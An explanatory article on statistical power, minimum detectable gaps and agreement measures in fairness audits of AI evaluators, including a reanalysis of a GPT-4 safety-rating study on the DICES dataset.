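# Statistical power and sample size in fairness audits of AI evaluators

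## What an audit of an AI evaluator compares, and what statistical power means

An AI evaluator is a model that rates, ranks or labels text or people's work in place of a human. A fairness audit checks whether the evaluator treats groups of people differently, either by matching one group's judgments more closely than another's or by making larger errors on one group's work. Auditors can examine only a sample of what the evaluator does, and chance can make that sample show a gap that does not exist or hide one that does. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a gap of a stated size if that gap exists. An audit with low power will usually detect no gap, even when the evaluator favours one group.

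### Where evaluators replace human ratings

Researchers often use an LLM judge, which is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) instructed to grade or compare texts, because it can assess many more texts than people can. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether language models follow the norms of research integrity, two LLM judges both returned valid verdicts on 20,548 responses, while three people labelled a sample of 1,000.

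A reward model rates responses during the training of a language model. People rank alternative responses to the same prompt, developers train the reward model to predict those rankings, and its scores then guide the language model's training (Elle, 2025, *Reward Model Perspectives*). If the reward model is biased towards one group's preferences, the language model can learn the same bias.

Safety classifiers label content as breaking or not breaking a set of rules. By June 2026, AI already did half of all content review at Meta, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). In the company's own tests, its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average. Yet *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the *Guardian* the systems handle nuance poorly, particularly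 outside English. Both could be true, because average accuracy can rise while posts in one language get worse treatment than before. Detecting this requires comparing language groups.

Since December 2023 an automated engine has graded written answers on Texas's state school tests, with humans reviewing a quarter of the scores. State officials say the engine differs from generative AI, and estimate that scoring by hand would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. In spring 2026 the state received 64,489 requests to rescore reading exams and raised more than 13,300 scores (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). Researchers have also tried using LLMs to score essays. The synthesis *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) found that agreement with human raters varied substantially, both between and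 within studies.

### Whose judgments, and whose work

An audit can test whose judgments an AI evaluator reproduces or whose work it scores accurately. The first kind of audit compares groups of raters (the people who judge the items), and the second compares groups of people whose essays, posts or applications the evaluator judges. In both, the agreement gap is the difference between two groups in how well the evaluator agrees with human judgments, but data collected for one kind of audit can't easily be used for the other.

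Raters disagree about which comments are offensive, and often there is no correct answer, but an auditor can measure which raters an evaluator agrees with most closely. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 models with human raters on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. When the models were not instructed to adopt anyone's viewpoint, they came closest to White, college-educated raters. This comparison required several ratings of the same text and a record of each rater's gender, age, race and education. The data held 43,402 judgments of 7,210 texts, or about six per text. When six ratings are split by race and education, some groups will have only one rater for a given text, or none.

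Many evaluations of LLM judges lack the data to compare agreement across groups of people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 LLM judges with three expert raters on each of 1,994 items, which is plenty for measuring overall agreement. But all the raters came from a North American pool, so the results cannot show whether the judges agree equally well with people elsewhere.

An audit of whether an AI evaluator scores some groups of writers more accurately than others needs the writers' traits and human scores that the auditor is willing to treat as the standard. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) compared an LLM's scoring errors by the writers' gender and first language. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide* (2025) subtracted the LLM's score from the human score and compared the differences by the writers' race and age.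 Neither comparison requires knowing who the human graders were. However, if human graders mark one group down unfairly, an evaluator that copies them will look accurate for that group.

The Texas rescores are a large set of data, but they can't show whether the engine undergrades, say, students who grew up speaking another language. An auditor would need each writer's first language, the engine's score and a human score for a representative sample of essays. The essays that districts choose to contest are not representative. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) gives size and representativeness as separate requirements for this reason. More essays reduce the error that comes from chance, but they don't correct a sample that comes from the wrong population. Power calculations cover only the error from chance.

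### An invented audit

Suppose an evaluator labels online comments as offensive or acceptable, and an auditor wants to know whether it agrees with raters under 40 more often than with raters over 40. She recruits 386 people from each age group. Each person labels one comment that no one else labels, and she records whether the evaluator chose the same label. Suppose also that across all the people and comments she might have drawn, the evaluator agrees with 80% of the younger raters' judgments and 75% of the older raters'. The true agreement gap is then 0.05, which she has to estimate from her sample.

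With a different 386 people in each group she would have got a somewhat different estimate. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that comes from sampling alone. For a rate $p$ from $n$ independent judgments it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and for the difference between two separate samples the squares add up, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out for tests of language models. Here that gives

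$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{386}+\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{386}}\approx 0.03.$$

The null hypothesis is the assumption the auditor tests against her data, usually that the true gap is zero. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general version, that the gap is no larger than some tolerance, which may be zero. The significance level is the probability of declaring a gap when the null hypothesis is true. The auditor fixes it in advance, by convention at 5%. If there were no gap, 95% of estimates would land within 1.96 standard errors of zero, so she declares a gap only when her estimate is farther from zero than that. In this audit the threshold is 1.96 × 0.03, or about 0.059.

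Researchers often report the same comparison as a P value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as theirs if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were true. A P value below 0.05 means the estimate is beyond the threshold.

Now for the power. Over many repetitions of this audit, the estimates would scatter around the true gap of 0.05 with a typical spread of 0.03. Only the ones beyond 0.059 would count as significant. That threshold sits 0.29 standard errors above the true gap, and about 38% of a normal curve lies beyond that point. So the auditor has a 38% chance of detecting a gap that is really there, and a 62% chance of missing it (own calculation, with a two-sided test and normally distributed estimates). Other true gaps would give her other chances:

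| True gap | Gap in standard errors | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 0.67 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 1.67 | 38% |
| 0.059 | 1.96 | 50% |
| 0.084 | 2.80 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 3.33 | 92% |

These are our own calculations, using the same assumptions and holding the standard error at 0.03. They also show why "this study has 80% power" means little unless the size of the gap is stated.

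### The minimum detectable gap

Planners usually work backwards from the power they want, most often 80%, to the smallest true gap the study would detect with that probability. This is called the minimum detectable gap.

The table already contains the reasoning. A true gap that sits exactly on the significance threshold gives only a 50% chance of detection, because half the estimates fall short of it. To get 80% of the estimates past the threshold, the true gap has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out, since 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. Adding the two distances gives the rule:

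$$\text{minimum detectable gap}=(z_{\text{significance}}+z_{\text{power}})\times\text{SE}=(1.96+0.84)\times\text{SE}\approx 2.8\times\text{SE}.$$

Miller gives this formula for comparing two language models. Singh and colleagues use the same sum of two *z* values to compute sample sizes for groups. *Sample size and design for continuous outcomes*, a set of notes on the textbook *Regression and Other Stories*, shortens the formula to 2.8 standard errors. For 90% power, an auditor replaces 0.84 with 1.28, which raises the multiplier to about 3.2.

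In the invented audit, the minimum detectable gap is 2.8 × 0.03 = 0.084. Lowering it to 0.05 would require a standard error of about 0.018. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, the auditor would have to recruit about 1,090 people per group instead of 386 (own calculation, same agreement rates). This is a favorable case because every judgment comes from a different person about a different comment. If a few raters judged many comments each, their judgments would not be independent, and the simple formula would generally underestimate the standard error.

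A study can detect a gap smaller than the minimum detectable gap of 2.8 standard errors, but not reliably, because the significance threshold is lower. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student writing with LLM help, reports a gap of 0.661 standard deviations in its control condition, which had 20 essays for each gender. The gap was significant (P = 0.045), although the paper puts the minimum detectable gap for that condition at 0.909. With 20 essays per gender, the standard error is about 0.32 and the significance threshold is about 0.62, which the estimate exceeded. A repeat of the study with a true gap of 0.661 would miss it nearly half the time (own calculation).

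### What a non-significant result leaves open

Suppose the invented audit estimates a gap of 0.04, which is below 0.059, with a P value of 0.18. Many people would report this as "no difference between age groups".

The confidence interval shows why that is wrong. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from about −0.02 to 0.10. It contains every gap that a 5% test on these data would fail to reject. (Over many valid studies, 95% of such intervals contain the true value, but this is not the probability that this particular interval does.) Zero and 0.08 are both in the interval, and they fit the data equally well because they are equally far from the estimate of 0.04.

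In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list this error among 25 common misreadings of statistics. They point out that a large P value means the data would not be unusual under the null hypothesis, but the same is true under many other hypotheses. In a small study, noise can hide even a large effect.

The auditor has learned little from her non-significant result. It had a 95% chance of occurring if the true gap was zero and a 62% chance if it was 0.05, so non-significance alone favours "no gap" by odds of only about 1.5 to 1. Her actual estimate of 0.04 slightly favours a gap, even though it is not significant, because that estimate is about 2.3 times as likely if the true gap is 0.05 as if it is zero (own calculations).

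Real studies often lack statistical power. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, the condition with a neutral LLM had 21 essays for one gender and 20 for the other. The minimum detectable gap was 0.875 standard deviations, and the estimated gap was 0.22, which was not significant. The paper attributes the lack of significance to insufficient power rather than an absence of bias. Power was low, but the data can't rule out an absence of bias, because the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.8 (own calculation) and is consistent with both no bias and a large bias.

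*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how sensitive LLM judges are to the wording of their prompts, is more careful. It counts 13 of 20 comparisons on one task and 13 of 24 on another as too small to detect an effect of the size they reported, and warns that a small estimate from such a comparison is no evidence of a small effect. The warning is right, but the count is a slightly odd measure. An estimate exceeds its own minimum detectable effect when it exceeds 2.8 standard errors, so the count amounts to applying a stricter P-value cut-off of about 0.005. Greenland and colleagues similarly object that power calculated from the observed result only restates the P value. An auditor does better to decide beforehand what size of gap would matter, and then check whether the confidence interval rules it out.

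Reporting the interval also helps readers interpret a non-significant result. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistics. In work with Australian students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when shown a significance test, compared with 13% when shown a confidence interval.

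Statistical power matters more in auditing than in most research because the usual null hypothesis, that there is no gap, favours whoever built the model. The less data anyone collects, the more likely a biased evaluator is to pass. Singh and colleagues think this setup suits external auditors, such as regulators, who aim to show that a model is unfair. For a developer who wants to conclude that its own model is fair, they suggest swapping the hypotheses, so that the developer has to produce evidence that the gap is small. Equivalence tests are based on this idea.

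## A safety-rating audit that was too small to decide

In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had 39,200 judgments, far more than the 772 in the invented audit, and still could not establish whether an AI evaluator agrees with some groups of raters more than with others. They asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to judge whether a chatbot's replies were safe, and compared its answers with those of 112 people. These raters came from ten groups defined by race and gender, so each group had only about 11 people.

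### The conversations and the raters

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected the human ratings in *DICES Dataset*. They selected 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke LaMDA, a Google chatbot, into giving an undesirable or unsafe answer. Each of 123 people in the United States rated the chatbot's last reply in every conversation by answering 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A rating counted as unsafe if at least one answer was "yes".

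The study had a crossed design, meaning every rater judged every conversation, so no group could have disagreed with GPT-4 more because it happened to get harder conversations. The number of ratings per conversation was also unusually high. Aroyo and colleagues note that most such projects collect three to five, and they collected more so that comparisons between demographic groups would have statistical power.

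But they balanced their recruitment by age and race, not by race and gender. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, counted the raters in each race-gender group after Aroyo and colleagues had removed 19 people for poor-quality work:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 9 | 12 |
| Black | 16 | 7 |
| Latinx | 12 | 10 |
| Multiracial | 4 | 9 |
| White | 16 | 9 |

Those removals matter when groups are this small. The 19 people removed had, for example, worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label. Comparing the counts before and after shows that 14 of them were men and none was Latinx. Movva and colleagues instead removed only the 11 people whose labels disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time, which left 112. Neither rule is obviously right, since a rater who calls nearly everything safe may be careless or sincere.

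### How well GPT-4 matched the whole pool

GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence analysis of each conversation and then scored it from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (definitely unsafe). Movva and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more as unsafe to match the form of the human ratings. They then correlated GPT-4's converted ratings with the share of human raters who had called each conversation unsafe. A correlation, written *r*, is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

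GPT-4's correlation with the average rating was 0.59, which put it at the 81st percentile of raters. The median rater's correlation was 0.51, and the middle half of raters fell between 0.44 and 0.58. The average of three people's ratings did better than GPT-4, with a correlation of 0.72.

GPT-4 rated 27 conversations as safe that most raters called unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given advice. In one, a user admits to cheating on his wife and the chatbot recommends open and honest communication. About 77% of raters called this reply unsafe, while GPT-4 gave it the safest possible score. An audit by group tests whether raters who side with GPT-4, like the 23% who did not call this reply unsafe, come disproportionately from certain groups.

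All of these figures are for 2024 models. The GPT-4 version dates from January, and the newer GPT-4o did worse, at 0.51. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) have since tested more recent models on the same conversations in *AltRA-Test*. Four models passed as substitutes for a human rater in the whole pool, but three of them narrowly failed among Latinx raters.

### The test for group differences

Movva and colleagues tested the ten groups in four steps:

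1. For each group, they calculated the share of its raters who called each conversation unsafe. This gave 350 numbers per group.
2. They correlated those numbers with GPT-4's ratings of the same conversations.
3. They shuffled the race and gender labels among the 112 raters, left everyone's ratings as they were, and calculated the ten correlations again. After a shuffle, the group labelled "Latinx women" is a random set of raters, as large as the real group.
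4. They repeated the shuffle 5,000 times and, for each group, found the interval that contained the middle 99% of the shuffled correlations.

This is a permutation test. Its null hypothesis is that race and gender are unrelated to how well a rater agrees with GPT-4. If that is true, the real labels are no different from shuffled ones, and a group's real correlation should usually fall inside its interval.

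Prabhakaran and colleagues had already used this kind of test on the same data, because the standard formulas assume independent judgments. Here each rater made 350 judgments and each conversation received more than a hundred, so the judgments are not independent. Shuffling raters rather than individual ratings preserves the dependence within raters and within conversations.

It also keeps group sizes the same, which makes the comparison fair. The average of a dozen people's ratings is noisier than the average of 112, so GPT-4 will usually correlate less well with it. The interval for Latinx women ran from 0.44 to 0.64, centred on 0.54 rather than 0.59. An auditor who compared each group's correlation directly with 0.59 could conclude that GPT-4 agreed less with almost every group.

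The intervals cover 99% rather than the usual 95% because running ten tests raises the chance of at least one false finding. This adjustment is called a Bonferroni correction. None of the ten groups fell outside its interval.

### The gap this test could have detected

The interval for Latinx women is enough to calculate a minimum detectable gap. A 99% interval extends 2.58 standard errors to each side of its centre. The standard error is therefore

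$$\text{SE}=\frac{0.64-0.44}{2\times 2.58}\approx 0.039,$$

and for 80% power

$$\text{minimum detectable gap}=(2.58+0.84)\times 0.039\approx 0.13.$$

For the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap, GPT-4's true correlation with Latinx women would have to be about 0.67 or higher, or 0.41 or lower. The gap is the difference between that correlation and GPT-4's correlation with a random set of raters of the same size. This is our own calculation, and it assumes that the shuffled correlations follow a normal curve and that a real gap would not change their spread.

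That is a large gap, given that GPT-4 and the much weaker GPT-3.5 differed by 0.11 on the same safe-or-unsafe scale when each used its better prompt. If GPT-4's agreement with Latinx women differed from the norm by 0.08, its whole lead over the median rater, the test would have had about a 30% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of 0.05, the chance would have been about 10% (own calculations).

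Some of the other comparisons would have been even weaker. For a group of four, such as the multiracial women in the table above, the minimum detectable gap would be well over 0.2. For a direct comparison between two groups of a dozen, it would be nearly 0.2, because both correlations would then have the error of a group that small (own calculations, assuming that the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size). Halving the minimum detectable gap in any of these comparisons would therefore take about four times as many raters per group.

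### Differences between raters in the same group

Movva and colleagues also correlated each person's ratings with GPT-4's. The standard deviation of these correlations was 0.107 across all raters, and within groups it ranged from 0.075 among Latinx women to 0.132 among Asian men. This variation within groups, called rater variance, is a main reason why small groups give unreliable results, since a different dozen Latinx women could have agreed with GPT-4 noticeably more or less.

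The paper also concludes that most of the variation in agreement with GPT-4 must come from something other than race and gender. If race and gender predicted agreement, people in the same group should be more alike than people in the whole pool, and the standard deviations within groups should be consistently below 0.107, but they were not.

That conclusion is fair for individuals, but it reveals little about the size of the gaps between groups. If two equally large groups have average correlations with GPT-4 that differ by 0.05, and the standard deviation across the whole pool is 0.107, the standard deviation within each group will be about 0.104. Groups of 11 are too small to detect that drop, because chance alone typically moves their standard deviations by about a fifth. The range from 0.075 to 0.132 is about what ten groups with identical spreads would produce (own calculations). So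 race and gender can be poor predictors of how one person will agree with GPT-4 even when the gap in agreement between groups is large enough to matter.

### Why the same data could show that groups rate differently

Prabhakaran and colleagues did find group differences in these data, but they compared the raters only with one another and did not include AI evaluators. For each group, they divided the members' level of agreement among themselves by their level of agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 suggests that the group has a distinct shared view.

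White men had the highest ratio of agreement within the group to agreement with other raters, 1.26. They scored 0.218 among themselves and 0.173 with other raters, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly 3 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 in the whole pool. There were no significant differences by age or gender alone.

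The paper compares 20 groups on seven measures, for 140 results in all. Of these, 32 had a P value below 0.05, but only six remained significant after a correction for the number of tests: four for White men, one for White raters as a whole and one for Latinx women (own count). By chance alone, about 14 of the 140 would fall below 0.05, rather than 7, because the paper's P value counts only the shuffles on the side where the result fell (own calculation). The evidence that White men rated differently is good, but the evidence for most other groups is weak.

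Two groups can rate conversations differently and still agree equally with GPT-4. Suppose White men were 10 percentage points less likely than another group to call each conversation unsafe. GPT-4's correlation with both groups would be identical, because subtracting the same amount from every number leaves a correlation unchanged. Groups can also disagree about particular conversations in ways that cancel out. GPT-4's ratings might be closer to one group's on medical advice and to another's on stereotypes, with the same overall correlation for both.

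An agreement gap appears only to the extent that GPT-4's ratings follow one group's distinctive views more closely than another's. The gap will often be much smaller than the underlying difference in ratings, but the error from having few raters does not shrink with it. An auditor must compare uncertain agreement scores, each estimated from about 11 people. Movva and colleagues write that the dataset has the power to identify differences in ratings but not differences in agreement with GPT-4. This slightly overstates its power to identify rating differences, since power depends on the size of the difference and the data revealed only a few of the largest.

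Small groups also weaken a third result in the paper. Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe, and its predictions had almost no correlation with the recorded differences. GPT-4 did no better when they looked only at conversations that minority raters had called unsafe more often than White raters by over 20 percentage points, but many of those differences could be noise. If each group has 23 raters and a third of each population would call a conversation unsafe, chance alone produces a difference that large in the same direction 7% to 8% of the time (own calculation). Even a model with accurate information about each population's views could not have predicted the differences that arose by chance.

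### What the authors concluded

Movva and colleagues concluded that the dataset is too small to settle whether GPT-4's agreement with raters differs by race and gender. They write that their results "do not disprove meaningful demographic differences in alignment", and that the lack of significant gaps does not make GPT-4 neutral in its values. Because race and gender explained little of the variation between individuals, they recommend larger datasets that also record other traits, such as raters' past experience of online harm.

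## How agreement with a group is measured, and why small groups can look worse

The way an auditor measures agreement can make an evaluator appear to match one group better than another when it matches both equally well. Correlation with a group's average rating makes agreement with small groups look worse, which is why GPT-4's correlation in the DICES data was about 0.54 with the average of a random dozen raters and 0.59 with the average of the whole pool. Some other measures are affected by how often a group uses each label, and others by how much its members disagree with one another.

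### Agreement on labels

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the evaluator and a human gave the same label. The human label can be one rater's or the majority vote of several. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, give the example of an evaluator that always answers "positive", on items where 60% of people would say the same. It agrees with 60% of individual judgments but appears to do better against majority votes, because a majority vote is "positive" more often than a single rater's label is. With three raters per item the expected agreement is 65%, and with eleven it is 75% (own calculation). Two groups with identical opinions would therefore show a gap of ten percentage points if the auditor had three raters from one and eleven from the other.

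Percent agreement can also be high for a useless evaluator. If a tenth of conversations are unsafe, an evaluator that calls every conversation safe will agree with an accurate rater 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa deals with this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_c}{1-p_c}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_c$ is the chance agreement, which the evaluator and the rater would reach if each kept the same label frequencies but assigned labels to items at random. The target is still one rater's labels, but only agreement beyond chance counts, so the evaluator that calls everything safe gets a kappa of 0.

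This subtraction makes kappa depend on how common each label is (the base rate). Suppose the evaluator and the rater agree on 90% of items. If they each call half of the items unsafe, then $p_c=0.5^2+0.5^2=0.50$ and kappa is 0.80. If they each call a tenth unsafe, then $p_c=0.1^2+0.9^2=0.82$ and kappa is 0.44 (own calculation).

Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show the same effect in eye examinations of dogs. Two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, but kappa was only 0.18 because both examiners passed nearly all the eyes. When the researchers altered the data to make passes and fails about equally common while keeping the 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

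LLM judges can also have a kappa far below their raw agreement. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the judge with the highest kappa on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, matched the reference label 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. These figures imply a chance agreement of 69% (own calculation), well above the 50% that two equally common labels would give. The paper attributes such drops to balanced labels, but unbalanced labels cause them by raising chance agreement.

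In a crossed design, base rates usually distort group comparisons only a little, because every group judges the same items. In the DICES data, for example, White men chose "safe" more often than the whole pool. If an evaluator called a third of the conversations unsafe and agreed with 80% of both sets of judgments, its kappa would be 0.52 with White men and 0.55 with the pool (own calculation). The distortion can be much larger when groups judge different items, or when an auditor compares groups of writers whose posts break the rules at different rates.

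The simplest safeguard is to report percent agreement next to kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does this because safety labels are often lopsided. Kowalska and colleagues also recommend reporting agreement separately for each label. Their two examiners had 94% agreement on passes but only 22% on fails. An auditor who is willing to treat the human labels as correct can average the evaluator's accuracy on the unsafe items and its accuracy on the safe ones, as *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends. This average doesn't depend on how many items are unsafe.

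Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea of kappa to any number of raters, to missing ratings and to scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels of the same item and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the labels had nothing to do with the items. In his example, two people agree on six of ten yes-or-no items and alpha is 0.095. Cohen's kappa for the same data is 0.091 (own calculation), so alpha has the same dependence on base rates.

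Alpha can mislead an auditor in another way, because it treats the evaluator as just another rater. If she adds the evaluator to a group of 11 human raters and calculates alpha for all 12, 55 of the 66 possible pairs compare two humans, so the result mostly measures how much the humans agree with each other. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) introduces a version of kappa that compares two groups by counting only pairs with one label from each. The paper uses it to compare pools of raters in different cities, but an evaluator could replace one of the pools.

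### Agreement with averages and distributions

When an evaluator gives scores, auditors often correlate them with the group's average rating of each item, as Movva and colleagues did. The target is then the group's typical opinion. For evaluator scores $E$ and group averages $\bar{y}$, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\text{cov}(E,\bar{y})}{\text{sd}(E)\,\text{sd}(\bar{y})}.$$

Alternatively, the auditor can correlate the evaluator's scores with each member's ratings separately and then average the results, which makes each member's own judgments the target. With yes-or-no labels, this brings back the problem of base rates, because kappa and the correlation are identical when the evaluator and the member use "yes" equally often, as Wong and colleagues note.

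Two groups can have the same average rating even when their members' ratings are spread differently. Occhipinti and colleagues give the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. The men's ratings were 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women's were 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both sets average 2.5, so an auditor comparing averages would find any evaluator equally close to both groups.

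Occhipinti and colleagues instead use the earth mover's distance, which takes the group's whole distribution of ratings as the target. It measures how much probability someone would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn the evaluator's distribution into the group's. On a scale with $M$ points,

$$D=\sum_{m=1}^{M-1}\left|P_m-Q_m\right|,\qquad s=1-\frac{D}{M-1},$$

where $P_m$ is the probability that the evaluator gives to the lowest $m$ points together, and $Q_m$ is the share of the group's ratings at those points. The similarity score $s$ runs from 0 to 1. For the Reddit comment, the language model Llama 70B put 92% of its probability on the third and fourth points. Its similarity to the men's ratings is 0.76 and to the women's 0.64 (own calculation). With only four ratings from each group, though, the women's split may itself be an accident.

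### How noise in a group's average lowers the correlation

A group's true opinion of an item, $T$, is the average rating the item would get if the group had unlimited members and all of them rated it. An auditor who averages the ratings of $K$ members gets $T$ plus an error with variance $\sigma^2/K$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual ratings around $T$.

If these errors are unrelated to the evaluator's scores, they leave the covariance in the formula for $r$ unchanged on average. They do increase the standard deviation of the group's averages, which is in the denominator. The observed correlation is therefore too low:

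$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{R_K},\qquad R_K=\frac{\text{var}(T)}{\text{var}(T)+\sigma^2/K}.$$

$R_K$ is the reliability of the average, the share of its variance that reflects real differences between items. The Spearman-Brown formula gives it for any number of raters from the reliability of a single rater, $R_1$:

$$R_K=\frac{K R_1}{1+(K-1)R_1}.$$

Movva and colleagues provide the figure needed to apply this to the DICES data. They split the 112 raters at random into two halves, and the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95. That is the reliability of an average of 56 raters, so

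$$R_1=\frac{0.95}{56-55\times 0.95}\approx 0.25.$$

The formula matches other results from the same paper. It predicts that the correlation with the pool's average is 0.51 for one rater and 0.72 for the average of three, as Movva and colleagues report. It also predicts the 0.54 for a random dozen (own calculations, with each rater counted in the pool's average).

Now suppose that the evaluator's true correlation is 0.65 with every group. The auditor would see quite different numbers (own calculation):

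| Raters from the group | Reliability of their average | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 11 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

An evaluator that reproduced a group's true opinions perfectly would reach a correlation of only 0.76 with the average of four raters. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling, and it is lower for judgments on which people agree less. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which uses ratings of how safe street scenes look, estimates a single rating's reliability at 0.14. At that reliability, the ceiling is 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

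Adding items does not remove this bias, because the number of items doesn't appear in the formula. If an audit has 30 raters from one group and 4 from another, the false gap in the table is 0.13 whether they judge 350 conversations or 35,000. More conversations shrink the standard error around that false gap, so the auditor is more likely to declare it significant.

Movva and colleagues conclude from the correlation of 0.95 that noise in the human ratings does not explain GPT-4's disagreements with the consensus. That is right for the average of 112 people, but about a fifth of the variance in an 11-person group's average is noise.

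The bias could account for some large gaps in published work. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) correlated two LLMs' ratings of offensiveness with group averages in five datasets. In one, POPQUORN, GPT-4o mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with White raters' averages and 0.42 with Black raters' averages. But White people made up 79% of the sample and Black people 13%. With about eight ratings per comment, a typical comment would have six or seven from White raters and one or two from Black raters, if any.

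If a single rater's reliability were 0.25, as in the DICES data, an evaluator that matched both groups' true opinions equally well would still correlate at only about 0.45 with the Black raters' averages. With a reliability of 0.35, the correlation would be 0.49 (own calculations, assuming that comments were assigned to raters at random). So most of the gap could come from the number of ratings. Alipour and colleagues tested whether the differences between correlations were significant, but such a test accounts only for chance, and adding more comments would not remove this bias.

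### The same problem with distances between distributions

Having few ratings per comment also inflates the earth mover's distance. Suppose 40% of a group would call a comment offensive, and the evaluator predicts exactly 40%. The true distance is zero, but with only one rating the observed share is either 0% or 100%, so the average distance from the prediction is 0.48. With four ratings per comment it is 0.21, with 11 it is 0.12 and with 30 it is 0.07 (own calculations).

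The size of this error depends on the evaluator. If an evaluator assigns a 100% probability to the comment being offensive, its true distance and its average observed distance are both 0.60, however few ratings the auditor has. The false gap between small and large groups is therefore largest for the evaluators that come closest to people's real opinions.

Having few ratings can even make a worse evaluator look better. An evaluator that is certain the comment is not offensive has an average distance of 0.40 from a single rating, while an evaluator that is exactly right has a larger average distance, 0.48. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) proves that for any number of ratings, there is some divided population for which a completely certain prediction gets the best expected score.

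They recommend the Cramér distance, which adds up the squared differences between the cumulative shares instead of the absolute differences. In the yes-or-no example, if a share $q of a group would say yes, having few ratings adds $q(1-q)/K$ to every evaluator's expected distance. Comparisons between evaluators are fair because this amount is the same for all of them. Small groups still look worse, but an auditor with at least two ratings per item from each group can estimate the added amount and subtract it (own derivation).

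*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the earth mover's distance between LLMs' answers and those of survey groups with 15 to 350 respondents, on a ten-point scale. If a group's answers were spread evenly over the scale, a model that matched the group perfectly would appear to be about 0.8 points away from a sample of 15 and 0.16 points from a sample of 350 (own calculation). The paper identifies the worst-served groups by the lower end of a bootstrap interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling each group's respondents. This makes a small group less likely to top the list by chance, but it doesn't remove the bias, because drawing 15 answers from 15 adds more noise of the same kind.

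### What the remedies correct

An auditor can draw the same number of ratings per item from every group, calculate the agreement, and average the results over many random draws. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares models with people's judgments of meaning, does this to estimate reliability. Its items had 8 to 20 ratings each, so it drew 8 per item and repeated the draw 20 times. Occhipinti and colleagues use the same kind of control in their audit, with one rating per group.

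Drawing equal samples from each group makes groups of different sizes comparable, but it limits every group to the sample size of the smallest. With four ratings per group, a true gap of 0.10 between two correlations shrinks to 0.076, and with one rating it shrinks to 0.05 (own calculations). Shuffling the group labels, as in the DICES permutation test, also controls for group size, and it lets each group keep all its raters.

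An auditor can also undo the bias by dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_K}$, which is called the correction for attenuation. This recovers the true correlation if she knows the reliability, but she usually has to estimate it from the same few raters, and the estimate can be very poor. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges that rate work in different occupations, workers' average ratings had an estimated reliability of only 0.093, which gives a ceiling of about 0.30. The interval around the underlying estimate gives ceilings from 0.14 to 0.40 (own calculation), so the correction could multiply a correlation by between 2.5 and 7. The paper sensibly treats the ceiling as context that depends on its assumptions.

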